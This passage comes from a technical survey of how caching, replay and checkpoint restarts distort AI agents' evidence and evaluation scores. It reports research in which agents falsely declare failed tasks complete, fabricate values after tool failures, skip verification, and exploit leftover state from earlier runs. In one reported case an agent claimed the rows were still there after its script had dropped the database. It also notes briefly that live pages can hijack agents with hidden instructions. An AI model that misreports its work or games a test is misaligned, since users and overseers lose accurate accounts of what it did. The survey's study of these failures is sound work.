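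Safety is one reason to prefer stored pages, because a live page may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026) describes stored search results as the default in the standard modes of OpenAI's coding agent, as of May 2026. These results come from OpenAI's own index, which reduces the risk. ChatGPT has a comparable mode for organisations, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* notes that some regulated workspaces may have it on by default.

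In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer describes how Claude cited the correct documentation page but kept repeating an outdated limit, even after the user switched models and had it investigate again. The developer concluded that the cache was the most likely cause, which would explain why changing the model made no difference, and found no way to turn the cache off in Anthropic's chat product.

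### What a timestamp has to record

Anthropic's fetch results include a field called `retrieved_at`, the time at which the tool retrieved the content. The guide doesn't specify whether Claude sees this field, or whether a cached page keeps the time of the original fetch. If the field instead holds the time of the latest request, a page cached last week will look newly fetched. The timestamps in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would have the same problem if a cache were used, because they record when each message was completed.

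The age of a cache does not reliably show how old each result in it is. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with changing company data, varied the age of a cache and found no effect on the age of the retrieved data. Entries with a time to live of one day were about a day old, whether the cache was built one day or 28 days earlier. The useful timestamp is therefore when the harness fetched that particular result from the live source.

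A correct timestamp gives only the age of a result. The agent must also judge how fast the source changes, since a day-old definition is almost certainly still right but a day-old live price probably isn't. Cheng and colleagues' models were bad at this judgement. A harness that has the source's time to live can fetch the result again once it expires, which is likely to be more reliable than relying on the agent to react to a date.

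## Do agents know whether their actions took effect?

Agents often don't know whether their actions took effect. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier agents controlling robots and found that they ended 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts by declaring the task complete. These agents had live cameras, so stored results did not cause these errors. Caching and replay add to the problem by weakening the two main kinds of evidence an agent has about its own action, the tool's reply and a later look at the result.

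An agent is well calibrated about its actions if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the actions it is 90% sure worked should have worked. A well-calibrated agent can still be very unsure. An agent that is 97% sure of claims that are true 64% of the time is dangerous, because it has little reason to check them, and so does anyone who trusts it.

### What a reading or a success message can prove

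Suppose an agent changes a value in a database, reads it back and sees the old value. Either the write failed, or it succeeded and the reading is stale. Let f be the chance that a write fails, and σ the chance that the next reading is stale after a write that succeeded. A failed write always leaves the old value in place, so by Bayes' rule

P(write failed | old value) = f / [f + (1 − f)σ]

If 2% of writes fail, whether an agent knows that its write took effect depends almost entirely on the cache. The last column assumes that the agent repeats the write whenever it sees the old value.

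| Stale readings after a successful write | Chance that the write failed, given the old value | Needless repeats per 1,000 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1 |
| 1% | 67% | 10 |
| 10% | 17% | 98 |
| 100% | 2% | 980 |

An agent that doesn't know about the cache will reason as if the first row applied. If the third row applies instead, the agent will be about 95% sure that the write failed when the true chance is 17%. Per 1,000 writes, it will redo the 20 that failed and also repeat 98 that had worked. Repeating a write may be harmless if it sets a value to 7, but repeating an order for five lamps would order five extra.

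Reading the value again may not help, because a second request to the same cache returns the same stored entry. The chance that the action failed then stays at 17%. If each reading instead had an independent 10% chance of being stale, a second old value would raise that chance to 67%. An agent that treats the two cached readings as separate evidence therefore becomes more confident that the action failed without having learned anything. To learn more, the agent needs to wait until the entry expires or find a route that avoids the cache.

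The tool's reply can mislead in the other direction. If φ is the chance that a failed action still produces a success message, then

P(action worked | success message) = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + fφ]

If an action fails 30% of the time and only 1% of failures produce a success message, that message raises the agent's confidence that the action worked from 70% to 99.6%. A replay harness that returns the recorded "order placed" whatever the agent submitted has a φ of 1, meaning that every failure produces a success message. The agent's confidence should then stay at 70%, even though it sees the same words in both cases.

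### Commands that report success without acting

Live tools can also report success when they have done nothing. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines command-line programs that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. Agent harnesses usually start a program with its input closed, so the program cannot read an answer and falls back on a default. The default is often to do nothing, and some programs then exit with status 0, the code for success. The paper uses "false return" for a tool call that reports success although the requested action did not happen, and "false success" for an agent's claim to have finished a task that failed.

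Yang and colleagues ran 156 such commands with closed input. Eighty-one failed openly, 31 worked normally, 14 hung and 18 (11.5%) falsely reported success. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, removed nothing. The other 12 went ahead without the confirmation they would normally ask for. One of these, `ssh-keygen`, wrote a security key with an empty passphrase. Seven of the eight harnesses the researchers tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

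The 11.5% applies to commands chosen because they prompt for input, so the rate for ordinary commands must be far lower. In 89,047 public agent runs, Yang and colleagues found only 1,345 calls that waited for input. When they reran a sample of these, 70 commands waited for input again. Closing the input ended all 70, and 41 of them returned status 0 (success), including 12 that had not done their work.

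To test how agents interpret such returns, the team built pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a program asks a question before carrying out the required action. Five models each attempted 15 of the tasks with a question three times, for 225 runs per condition. In the last two conditions, a wrapper around each command uses information from the operating system to detect when a program is waiting for an answer, then interrupts the program.

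| What the harness does | Tasks completed | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the input | 153 | 34 |
| Leaves a terminal open at which nobody types | 158 | 28 |
| Interrupts the waiting program with a one-line notice | 162 | 20 |
| Interrupts it and reports what it was waiting for | 176 | 9 |

Agents claimed success in 34 of 72 failed runs with closed input, and in 9 of 49 with the full report. The same five models were used in every condition, so the difference came from what the harness let them see. The models date from 2024, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

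In one task, a database migration script prompted for confirmation, got none, dropped the database and returned status 0. The agent then reported that the rows were still there.

False successes are also hard to find afterwards. A classifier run on the transcripts flagged the most suspicious tenth of the runs and caught only 6 of the 34. This is unsurprising because a false return can look exactly like a true one, as could a success message supplied by a replay harness.

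Agents fabricate much less when a tool's response explicitly marks a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate roughly tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents invented answers in up to 38% of runs when they received partial data, but mostly admitted failure after outright denials.

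By this measure, a stale or replayed result is among the most dangerous faults, because it is complete, correctly formatted and has no error message.

### Stated confidence with and without a measurement

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured both how sure agents were of their work and whether it was right. Four models wrote code to build mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from written specifications. Each model tried each of 13 tasks three times, for 156 attempts per condition. Software measured every part exactly, so no human or model had to judge whether it met the specification.

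In the first condition, the agent wrote the code once and never saw the part. It claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, with an average confidence of 97%, but only 64% of those claims were correct. In 33 attempts, the agent claimed success although its code produced no valid part. Another 22 attempts (14.1%) produced a part that looked fine but failed at least one check. Rodrigues and colleagues call this a silent failure.

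In the second condition, the harness built the part and returned its measurements but not the targets or a verdict. The agent could not finish until it had seen measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 (3.2%), and 96% of claims were correct.

Rodrigues and colleagues summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort N answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

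ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0. In the table, each cell gives the result without measurements, then with them.

| Model | Average confidence | Attempts that succeeded | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 46% / 62% | 0.50 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 90% / 100% | 0.08 / 0.02 |
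| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 36% / 54% | 0.67 / 0.28 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.00 / 1.00 | 85% / 95% | 0.15 / 0.05 |

Across all four models, the error fell from 0.32 to 0.09. Average confidence hardly changed, so the error fell mostly because more of the agents' claims were true. Qwen3.7-Max stated a confidence of about 1.0 whether or not the part was right. For the other three models, confidence became a better guide to which parts were right.

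A further experiment gave agents the same measurements but dropped the rule about when to use them, so agents could declare a new version done without waiting for its results. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of correct claims fell from 96% to 68%. The rise in silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the fall in correct claims is too large for that. Two of the four models ran this experiment three months after the earlier one.

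The rule works only if the measurements describe the final part. Suppose the harness caches the measuring tool's results under a key that includes the file's name but not its contents. When the agent corrects the part and asks for new measurements, the harness returns those of the previous version. The agent has technically followed the rule, but its confidence in the corrected part is based on measurements of the old one.

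An agent can also make a false claim when its evidence is correct. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing, a hollow cylinder, whose bore stopped halfway through. The measurements showed this, and the agent mentioned in its final reply that the bore was half the required length, but it still declared the part done, with 60% confidence.

### Claims made without looking

The robot study shows the same weakness in newer models. Bai and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks in a simulator, such as building a house from a picture or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent had to decide when it was finished, since reaching the goal didn't end the episode. A separate program judged the physical outcome.

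| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge could detect from frames the agent had seen | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The last two rows come from a later analysis of 23 of the tasks and suggest that the agents usually had the evidence they needed but didn't use it. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model without the history of the attempt, so the model could recognise the failure. Perhaps an agent that has just carried out a plan expects to see it completed. Similarly, GPT-4o could find outdated notes on the ice grid when asked, but kept following them as it moved.

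Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement automatically and reporting failures to the agent. The share of failed episodes that ended with the agent falsely claiming success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% when the system also retried the failed action. But the number of false claims hardly changed, at 14, 13 and 15 respectively over 60 episodes in each condition. The share was lowest with retries only because more episodes failed.

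Checking each action can't replace checking the whole task, because a robot can perform every grasp correctly and still build the wrong house. A cache adds another way for this to happen, since every reply may have come from the real tool but at different moments, so that together the replies describe a task nobody completed.

### Habits from obliging environments

An agent that rarely checks whether its actions took effect may have learned that checking wastes time. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a memory system that writes lessons from an agent's finished tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions for later tasks. In a set of file-management tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as the agent and wrote the lessons. One lesson was headed "Trust Explicit tool Success Confirmations Without Redundant Verification". Under this lesson, the agent should move on after a clear confirmation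 and check only if the reply is ambiguous or reports an error, or if there is specific evidence of a problem.

The system recorded this as a lesson from failure, citing as evidence that the agent had copied or removed files, received a confirmation and then listed the directory anyway. The system's instructions were to treat tool results "as evidence, not success by themselves", but the confirmations in these tasks were apparently reliable enough for the opposite lesson to seem right.

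The lesson may well be sensible in that environment. As with repeating a lookup, a check is worthwhile only if the expected harm from missing a failure outweighs the effort of checking. If the code that moves a file also writes the confirmation, a false confirmation is very unlikely and checking only uses up steps. The memory system helped least on the file tasks, raising success from 64.0% to 67.3%, and nobody has tested the effect of this lesson alone.

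Outside the test, the same lesson can mislead agents. Its exceptions don't cover the worst cases, replayed and cached confirmations, because these are explicit and unambiguous. Under the lesson, an empty reply from a write command also counts as a success, which is risky on a real command line, where a program can skip its action and still return status 0.

A separate experiment in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* did use replay. If the agent called a recorded tool with the right arguments, the harness returned the recorded response. Otherwise, it returned a general failure message. The system's instructions for writing lessons defined any valid response as a success, whatever it contained. A success message in such an environment means only that the call matched the recording, so an agent that learns to treat it as proof that something happened has drawn that lesson from how the harness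 responds rather than from any effect of its actions.

Simulated worlds can also confirm actions accurately and show their effects immediately. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a language model simulates a phone with its apps and settings. The designers specify in advance what each action changes and returns. If an agent switches on a setting, the confirmation is true and the next reading shows the change. The simulator can refuse an action, for instance if headphones aren't paired yet, but it isn't meant to confirm an action that didn't happen. Claude Opus 4.5, which simulated the phone, was 98.6% consistent when the researchers repeated the same sequences of actions.

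That consistency helps here, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter are testing whether agents notice unstated needs, and an unreliable phone would confuse the result. But passing does not show how an agent copes with a false confirmation or a setting that takes a minute to appear. Training on many such worlds could also teach an agent that checking again never finds anything. Reinforcement learning with a naive cache could even penalise checking again, a harm that TVCACHE's history key avoids.

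An agent may skip a check in a test out of such a habit or because it believes nothing is at stake. The transcript would look the same either way.

### Checking what the action was meant to achieve

A safer approach is to check the result through some route other than the tool's own reply. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, through which the agent hears what happened, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. Agents usually assume that the two agree. The paper describes four situations in which they don't:

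- **Timeout after dispatch.** The server carries out the action, but the reply never arrives.
- **Delayed visibility.** The action succeeds, but the next reading still shows the old state.
- **Partial success.** Only some of the intended changes happen, and the reply may still report success.
- **Stale conflict.** The action fails because somebody else changed the data after the agent last read it.

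Delayed visibility is what a cached reading looks like to the agent, although here the delay comes from the service itself.

To handle these cases, a developer writes a postcondition for each action, a test of the world state that passes only if every intended effect is present. For an invoice, the postcondition requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. If it checked only that a row exists, it would also pass after a partial success.

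In the lamp shop, a better postcondition for an order of five lamps is "an order with this reference number exists, for five lamps, to the right address", because it depends only on what the agent did. "The stock level is 7" would be a poor postcondition, since another customer may have bought a lamp in the meantime.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put the check in a wrapper around the tool:

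1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and then tests the postcondition, which comes out as true, false or unknown.
4. If it is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the request with the same key. If it is unknown, the wrapper goes on checking until it runs out of attempts.

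They compared this wrapper with an agent that simply retried after an error. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, on two simulated office tasks with injected faults, in 25 runs per condition. These are the results at the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after dispatch and 25% had delayed visibility:

| | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with a repeated action, plain retry | Runs with a repeated action, wrapper |
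|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer's account | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice row, plain retry reached the correct final state in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%, so a correct final state does not rule out repeated actions. The account task is supposed to send exactly one welcome message, yet the wrapper scored 100% while repeating an action in a fifth of its runs. The task's formal postcondition covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages, which probably explains the discrepancy.

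In a separate run on the account task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time. That was about as good as the full wrapper (72%) and far better than plain retry (58%), so most of the benefit came from checking.

The wrapper tests the postcondition only when the reply is ambiguous, so it accepts a "success" replayed from stored results, as well as a partial success reported as complete. To catch these cases, it would have to test the postcondition after every important action, whatever the reply.

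The check can also be wrong if it reads through a cache. With the figures from the first table, if 10% of readings after a successful write are stale, a wrapper that sees the old state and concludes that the action didn't take effect will be wrong 83% of the time. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can't help when the verifier sees outdated state. A developer can let the verifier bypass the cache, or have it return "unknown" until enough time has passed for any entry stored before the action to expire.

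The idempotency key is the last protection if the check fails, but not every service accepts one. The paper's key is computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If a retry falls into the next block, the key changes and the server treats the retry as a new request. If a customer wants two identical orders within one block, the server may drop the second. The harness can avoid both problems by creating one key for each intended order and storing it for retries.

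### Restarting from a saved state

Long agent runs often crash or take a wrong turn, so many systems save checkpoints and let the agent resume from one. Resuming can leave the agent with old memories in a world that has since changed, whereas a cache shows an old state of the world to an agent whose memories are up to date.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task. Coding agents such as Cline mainly save project files. E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory and running programs. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, which gives the three basic cases:

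| What goes back to the saved point | What the agent then believes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | It has not acted yet | It acts again |
| The files or machine | Its later work is still in place | It relies on work that no longer exists |
| Both | Its memory matches the files | It repeats actions that reached the outside world |

In the lamp shop, restoring only the agent's memory to a point before the order makes it forget that it ordered five lamps. It checks the stock, gets the correct live count of 7, and orders five more. Unlike the agent in the cache example, it has no contradiction to notice, because 7 is an ordinary starting level.

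Wu and colleagues give an example of the second case. An agent repairs a security flaw, runs the tests and records that they passed. The system then restores the old files but keeps the agent's record. The agent submits the flawed version, believing it has been tested. Saving a whole virtual machine can lead to the same mistake if the agent's conversation is stored elsewhere.

Restoring both removes the conflict inside the sandbox, but restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email or a payment. Repeating a step can also change the evidence. In another of their examples, an agent runs a random sample of tests and one of them finds a defect, but the run crashes before it saves the result. After the restart, the agent draws a different sample, misses the defect and releases the software.

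Servers often catch repeated requests by checking whether a reference number has already been used. This works for ordinary programs, which resend an identical request when they retry, but a language model writes the request again and may make up a new number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code and a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. The agent repeated the transfer in all 10 trials with a restart and in none of the 10 without one. The restarts always went back to a checkpoint just before the transfer, so the trials show what happens when a restart comes at the worst moment but don't measure how often that occurs. Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated or lingering side effects for all 12 agent frameworks they examined.

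As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. If a restarted agent makes a request with the same meaning as one in the log, it gets the recorded reply and the action does not run again. The stored confirmation is correct here because the action really happened. A language model would decide whether two requests mean the same thing, but the researchers have not yet built the system, so its error rate is unknown. There is little research on the subject. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory.

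Many companies run agents on workflow software that repeats steps when it resumes a run. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in its documentation that a resumed run goes back to an earlier starting point and replays every step from there, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. It therefore tells developers to wrap anything random or with side effects in separate tasks. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* makes a similar distinction. Code that runs directly in the workflow must be deterministic, while steps that run as "Activities" have their own time limits and retry rules. Calls to a language model are usually not deterministic, so they should run as Activities.

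According to AWS's guide to durable execution, a step runs at least once by default, so it runs again if interrupted. Developers can choose "at most once" instead, which AWS recommends for actions such as charging a card or sending a text message. They must also turn off retries to rule out a second attempt.

The agent can't tell from either setting what happened to an interrupted payment. With "at least once", the payment may go through twice. With "at most once", it may not go through at all, even if the restarted agent remembers reaching the payment step. To find out, the agent has to look for the payment in a record outside both the checkpoint and the cache.

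### Separating the cache from the agent

Most of these experiments did not vary caching. Yang and colleagues changed how a program receives its input, Rodrigues and colleagues changed when an agent may claim to be done, and Bai and colleagues changed how an agent controls a robot. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues came closest by injecting delayed visibility, but always together with three other faults. The results show that agents misjudge their own actions and that better evidence helps, but not how much caching contributes to these misjudgments.

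A direct experiment could use a working copy of the lamp shop in which a known share of orders fails without notice. The harness would randomly choose whether the second stock reading is live, cached without a label, or cached with the time of the original reading. Separately, it would either reply to the order truthfully or always return "order placed". The same model would do the same tasks in all six conditions.

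The researchers would copy the agent after the reply and again after the reading, each time asking the copy how likely it is that the order worked. The original would continue without being asked, because the question might prompt it to check. The researchers would compare the stated probabilities with the actual outcomes and with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. They would also record whether the original ordered again, looked for the order by another route, or simply claimed success.

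The researchers should also vary how often readings are stale, and tell only some of the agents the rate. If 2% of orders fail, collecting 100 readings that show the old state would take about 850 runs when 10% of readings after a successful order are stale, but nearly 4,800 when 0.1% are. Raising the failure rate to 20% would bring both below 500 runs. The correct estimate of the probability that an order failed, given a reading that shows the old state, would then be 71% with the 10% stale rate and 99.6% with the 0.1% rate.

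If an agent gives the same estimate in both cases, even after learning how often readings are stale, it does not understand how caching affects its evidence. A timestamp or a warning would probably not help an agent that gives the right estimates but still orders five more lamps, because it has a different problem.

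## How should evaluators test, count and report what a cache did?

Evaluators should first identify the claim that the score has to support, because stored results suit some claims and undermine others. They then need to count repeated runs correctly, stop one run from affecting the next, and check a sample of the stored results against live tools.

### Matching the setting to the claim

Stored results are usually better for comparing models, since both models then see the same pages and prices. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a shared test setup for web agents in which researchers compare models by swapping the model and leaving the rest of the agent alone. Fixing the tool results also keeps the world outside the agent the same. But the comparison holds only for the stored results, and saving the pages can change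 the size of a lead, as it did in UniACE.

For at least some tasks, evaluators need live tools to estimate how often an agent will succeed in ordinary use. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use map services, points out that cached or simulated replies are usually more complete and better formed than those of a real business service, which sometimes returns nothing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends combining automated tests with monitoring after release. Monitoring shows how the agent performs for real users, but it finds problems only after users have run into them.

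Safety tests rarely allow live tools, so the evaluator needs a working copy or a simulator, and should report how realistic it is, for example by giving the realism win rate. An agent that deletes customer records in a convincing copy of the lamp shop is a reason for concern, but an agent that deletes nothing may have recognised the copy.

An evaluator can also run every task with cached results and rerun a random sample with live tools. *MapSatisfyBench* did this with 100 tasks and two models, and found the live and cached scores broadly consistent. But a sample of 100 can miss a sizeable gap. If live and cached runs disagree on 20 of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, about equally in both directions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates is about ±9 percentage points.

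Evaluators can also use the live sample to correct the score from the full cached run. Suppose an agent passes 70% of 1,000 tasks with cached results. The evaluator reruns 100 of them live, 70 of which had passed. Eight of those 70 fail and no other result changes. The estimated live pass rate is 62%, with an interval of about ±6 points, compared with ±9.5 from the 100 live results alone. If instead 14 of the 70 fail and 6 of the other 30 pass, the estimate is still 62%, but the interval widens to almost ±9 points, so the cached runs add very little precision. Some of that disagreement would also appear between two live runs, so the sample is worth running live twice.

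### When repeats are not new evidence

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Take an agent that runs 100 tasks five times each and succeeds half the time. If all 500 results were independent, the 95% interval would be

±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = ±4.4 points

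If a cache returns the same stored outcome for all five runs of a task, the evaluator really has only 100 results:

±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = ±9.8 points

Most cases fall in between. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. With m runs per task, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

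1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even without a cache, ρ is above zero because some tasks are harder than others. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so ρ is one third. If a cache makes a share h of the pairs of runs identical, and the other pairs keep their natural correlation ρ₀, then ρ = h + (1 − h)ρ₀.

| Five runs of each of 100 tasks | ρ | Design effect | 95% interval |
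|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 0 | 1 | ±4.4 |
| Live runs, with difficulty spread evenly | 0.33 | 2.3 | ±6.7 |
| The same, but half of the pairs share a stored outcome | 0.67 | 3.7 | ±8.4 |
| One stored outcome per task | 1 | 5 | ±9.8 |

On some benchmarks, using a cache loses little precision because repeated live runs would add little. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75. Five live runs of 100 such tasks would give an interval of about ±8.8 points, not much narrower than the interval from one stored outcome per task. Adding new tasks would improve the estimate more than repeating the same ones.

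These intervals describe how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the claim concerns only the 100 tasks in the test, differences in difficulty no longer add uncertainty, and caching widens the interval more. With difficulty spread evenly, five live runs per task would give about ±3.6 points, compared with ±8.0 for one stored outcome.

A cache can also distort measures of reliability. Anthropic describes pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts, and pass@k, the chance that it succeeds in at least one. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 42% and a pass@3 of 98%. If a cache repeats the first outcome three times, both measures come out at 75%, so the agent looks much more consistent than it is and less able to succeed on a retry.

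Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. If each task is a group and its five runs are identical, the calculation gives ±9.8 points without any special correction for the cache. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for these calculations. Grouping by task is not enough when several tasks use the same stored result. If 20 lamp shop tasks read the same outdated stock level, they may all fail together, so the evaluator should put them in one group.

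Sharing stored results is an advantage when the aim is to compare two models. If r is the correlation between the models' results on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If each model's score has a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference is ±13.9 points when the correlation between their scores, r, is 0, and ±9.8 when r is 0.5. In his example with r at 0.5, Miller says the variance falls by a third, but his formula gives a half. Stored tool results tend to raise r because an unlucky search result affects both models, but only if both mostly hit the cache. In StableToolBench, newer agents hit the cache less often than the agents that had filled it.

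### What evaluation software stores

Sharing tool results between models can help, but repeating a run is pointless if each repeat reuses the model's earlier responses. Inspect normally keeps the cached responses for each repetition separate, but developers can turn this off by setting `per_epoch=False`, according to UK AISI's documentation. Every repetition could then start with the same response, make the same first tool call and go on to duplicate the whole run.

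A cache that keeps repetitions separate within one evaluation can still replay them in the next. Inspect's cache key contains no label for the evaluation, so someone who runs the same five repetitions on Monday and Thursday gets Monday's responses twice and has five results per task, not ten. The documentation for Promptfoo, another testing tool, describes the same behaviour. Promptfoo keeps responses for 14 days by default, and users can request new ones with `--no-cache`.

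lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes two caches with very different rules. lmms-eval is a toolkit for testing models that handle images as well as text. Its main cache never stores a response that involved random sampling, so repeats remain distinct. A second cache, which some of its model connections use, files each response under the task's name and the question's number. By that key, a new prompt or a new sampling setting can still return the old answer.

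The main cache relies on the same request always producing the same response when random sampling is off. This isn't always true, because prompt caching on some servers can change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that published evaluations rarely report their cache settings and argues that they should.

Some tools store more than single responses. Strands Agents' *Result Caching* describes a store that keeps the whole result of a test case under the case's name. On a hit, the agent doesn't run at all, so a repaired agent gets its old result unless the developer clears the store. When only the grading has changed, reusing stored responses can save money. In *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), generating 50,000 responses once and regrading them three times cost $127.50 in total. Generating them again for each regrading would have raised the total to $510.

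LangChain's *experiment configuration* page describes both repetitions and a disk cache for identical calls. Repeated runs often begin with identical calls, so anyone who uses both features should check that the responses differ. The simplest test is to send one open-ended question ten times with random sampling on. If ten long answers match word for word, they almost certainly came from a cache.

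Occasional cache hits are harder to spot. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often models that grade answers change their verdict when they see the same answer again. Some verdicts changed, which rules out a cache that answers every repeat. But the provider may have answered some calls from storage, so the measured rates are lower bounds. The paper suggests making each request unique by adding a nonce, a random string that doesn't change the prompt's meaning.

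### State left by earlier runs

Runs can also affect each other through files, accounts and databases. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. In the July 2026 cyber test described earlier, one agent left accounts and other material that later agents found and used, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

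A partial reset can leave such traces without anybody noticing. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud provider sometimes reused a container for a later run and cleared only the working folder, leaving installed packages and temporary files in place. Agents had installed packages in 90 runs, so a later agent could have saved time by using them. The researchers found no sign that any agent read another's results, but they hadn't logged container IDs, so they couldn't tell which runs had shared a container.

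The grader can leave state behind too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on a simulated shop or airline with a database. The scoring function resets the database and carries out the correct actions to find out what the database should contain at the end, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it uses the first score. Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, so it compared the correct database with itself and passed even an agent that only said goodbye.

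To repair the scores, Chen repeated every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, which is strong evidence that the replay was faithful. The success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the ranking changed as well:

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
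| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault turned failures into passes, so it raised the weaker agents' scores at least as much as the stronger agents'. Two easy tests would have exposed it: scoring an agent that does nothing, and checking that scoring leaves the database unchanged.

Resetting the environment also fails if an earlier action is still in progress. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated this with recorded tool calls and a small local service. Run A sends the service a request to change a value, receives an acknowledgement and ends. Run B then sets the value it needs, but A's delayed change overwrites it. The overwrite happened in all 150 pairs of runs with a delay and in none of the 50 without one. It never happened when each run had its own copy of the value, or when the harness waited for A's change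 to finish before resetting the service and checking the result.

The delay also affected A's own score. Grading when A stopped gave 50 successes in 200, while waiting for the change gave 200. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so these counts show how the problem arises but not how common it is. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly explained what they reset or deliberately kept. None fully explained what happens to unfinished operations, although this didn't apply to two of them, whose tools finish before returning.

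Changing the order of the runs can reveal such effects. When Casheekar and Tangirala ran B before A, the interference disappeared. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds a new environment for every run and uses the same order of test conditions for every agent, which makes the comparison between agents fair. But if something did carry over between runs, a fixed order would mix its effect with that of the conditions, so a random order is safer when the evaluator isn't certain that the reset works.

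Some tests need state to persist. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies whether an agent saves a user's mistaken views and repeats them later, so the agent's files must persist from the first conversation to the follow-up. The harness keeps them during that run, then restores everything before the next run. If runs remain connected, Casheekar and Tangirala advise counting them as one unit.

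### Checks on the stored results

With the runs separated, the evaluator can look for errors in the cache itself. A sensible order is to start with the check that needs the fewest assumptions about what went wrong:

1. **Repeat a random sample of cache hits with the live tool.** This catches stale results and bad cache keys, whatever their cause. The sample should contain only lookups, since repeating a command could place a second order. If the result depends on the agent's earlier actions, the live call has to start from the same state. Calling the live tool twice shows how much its answers vary anyway.
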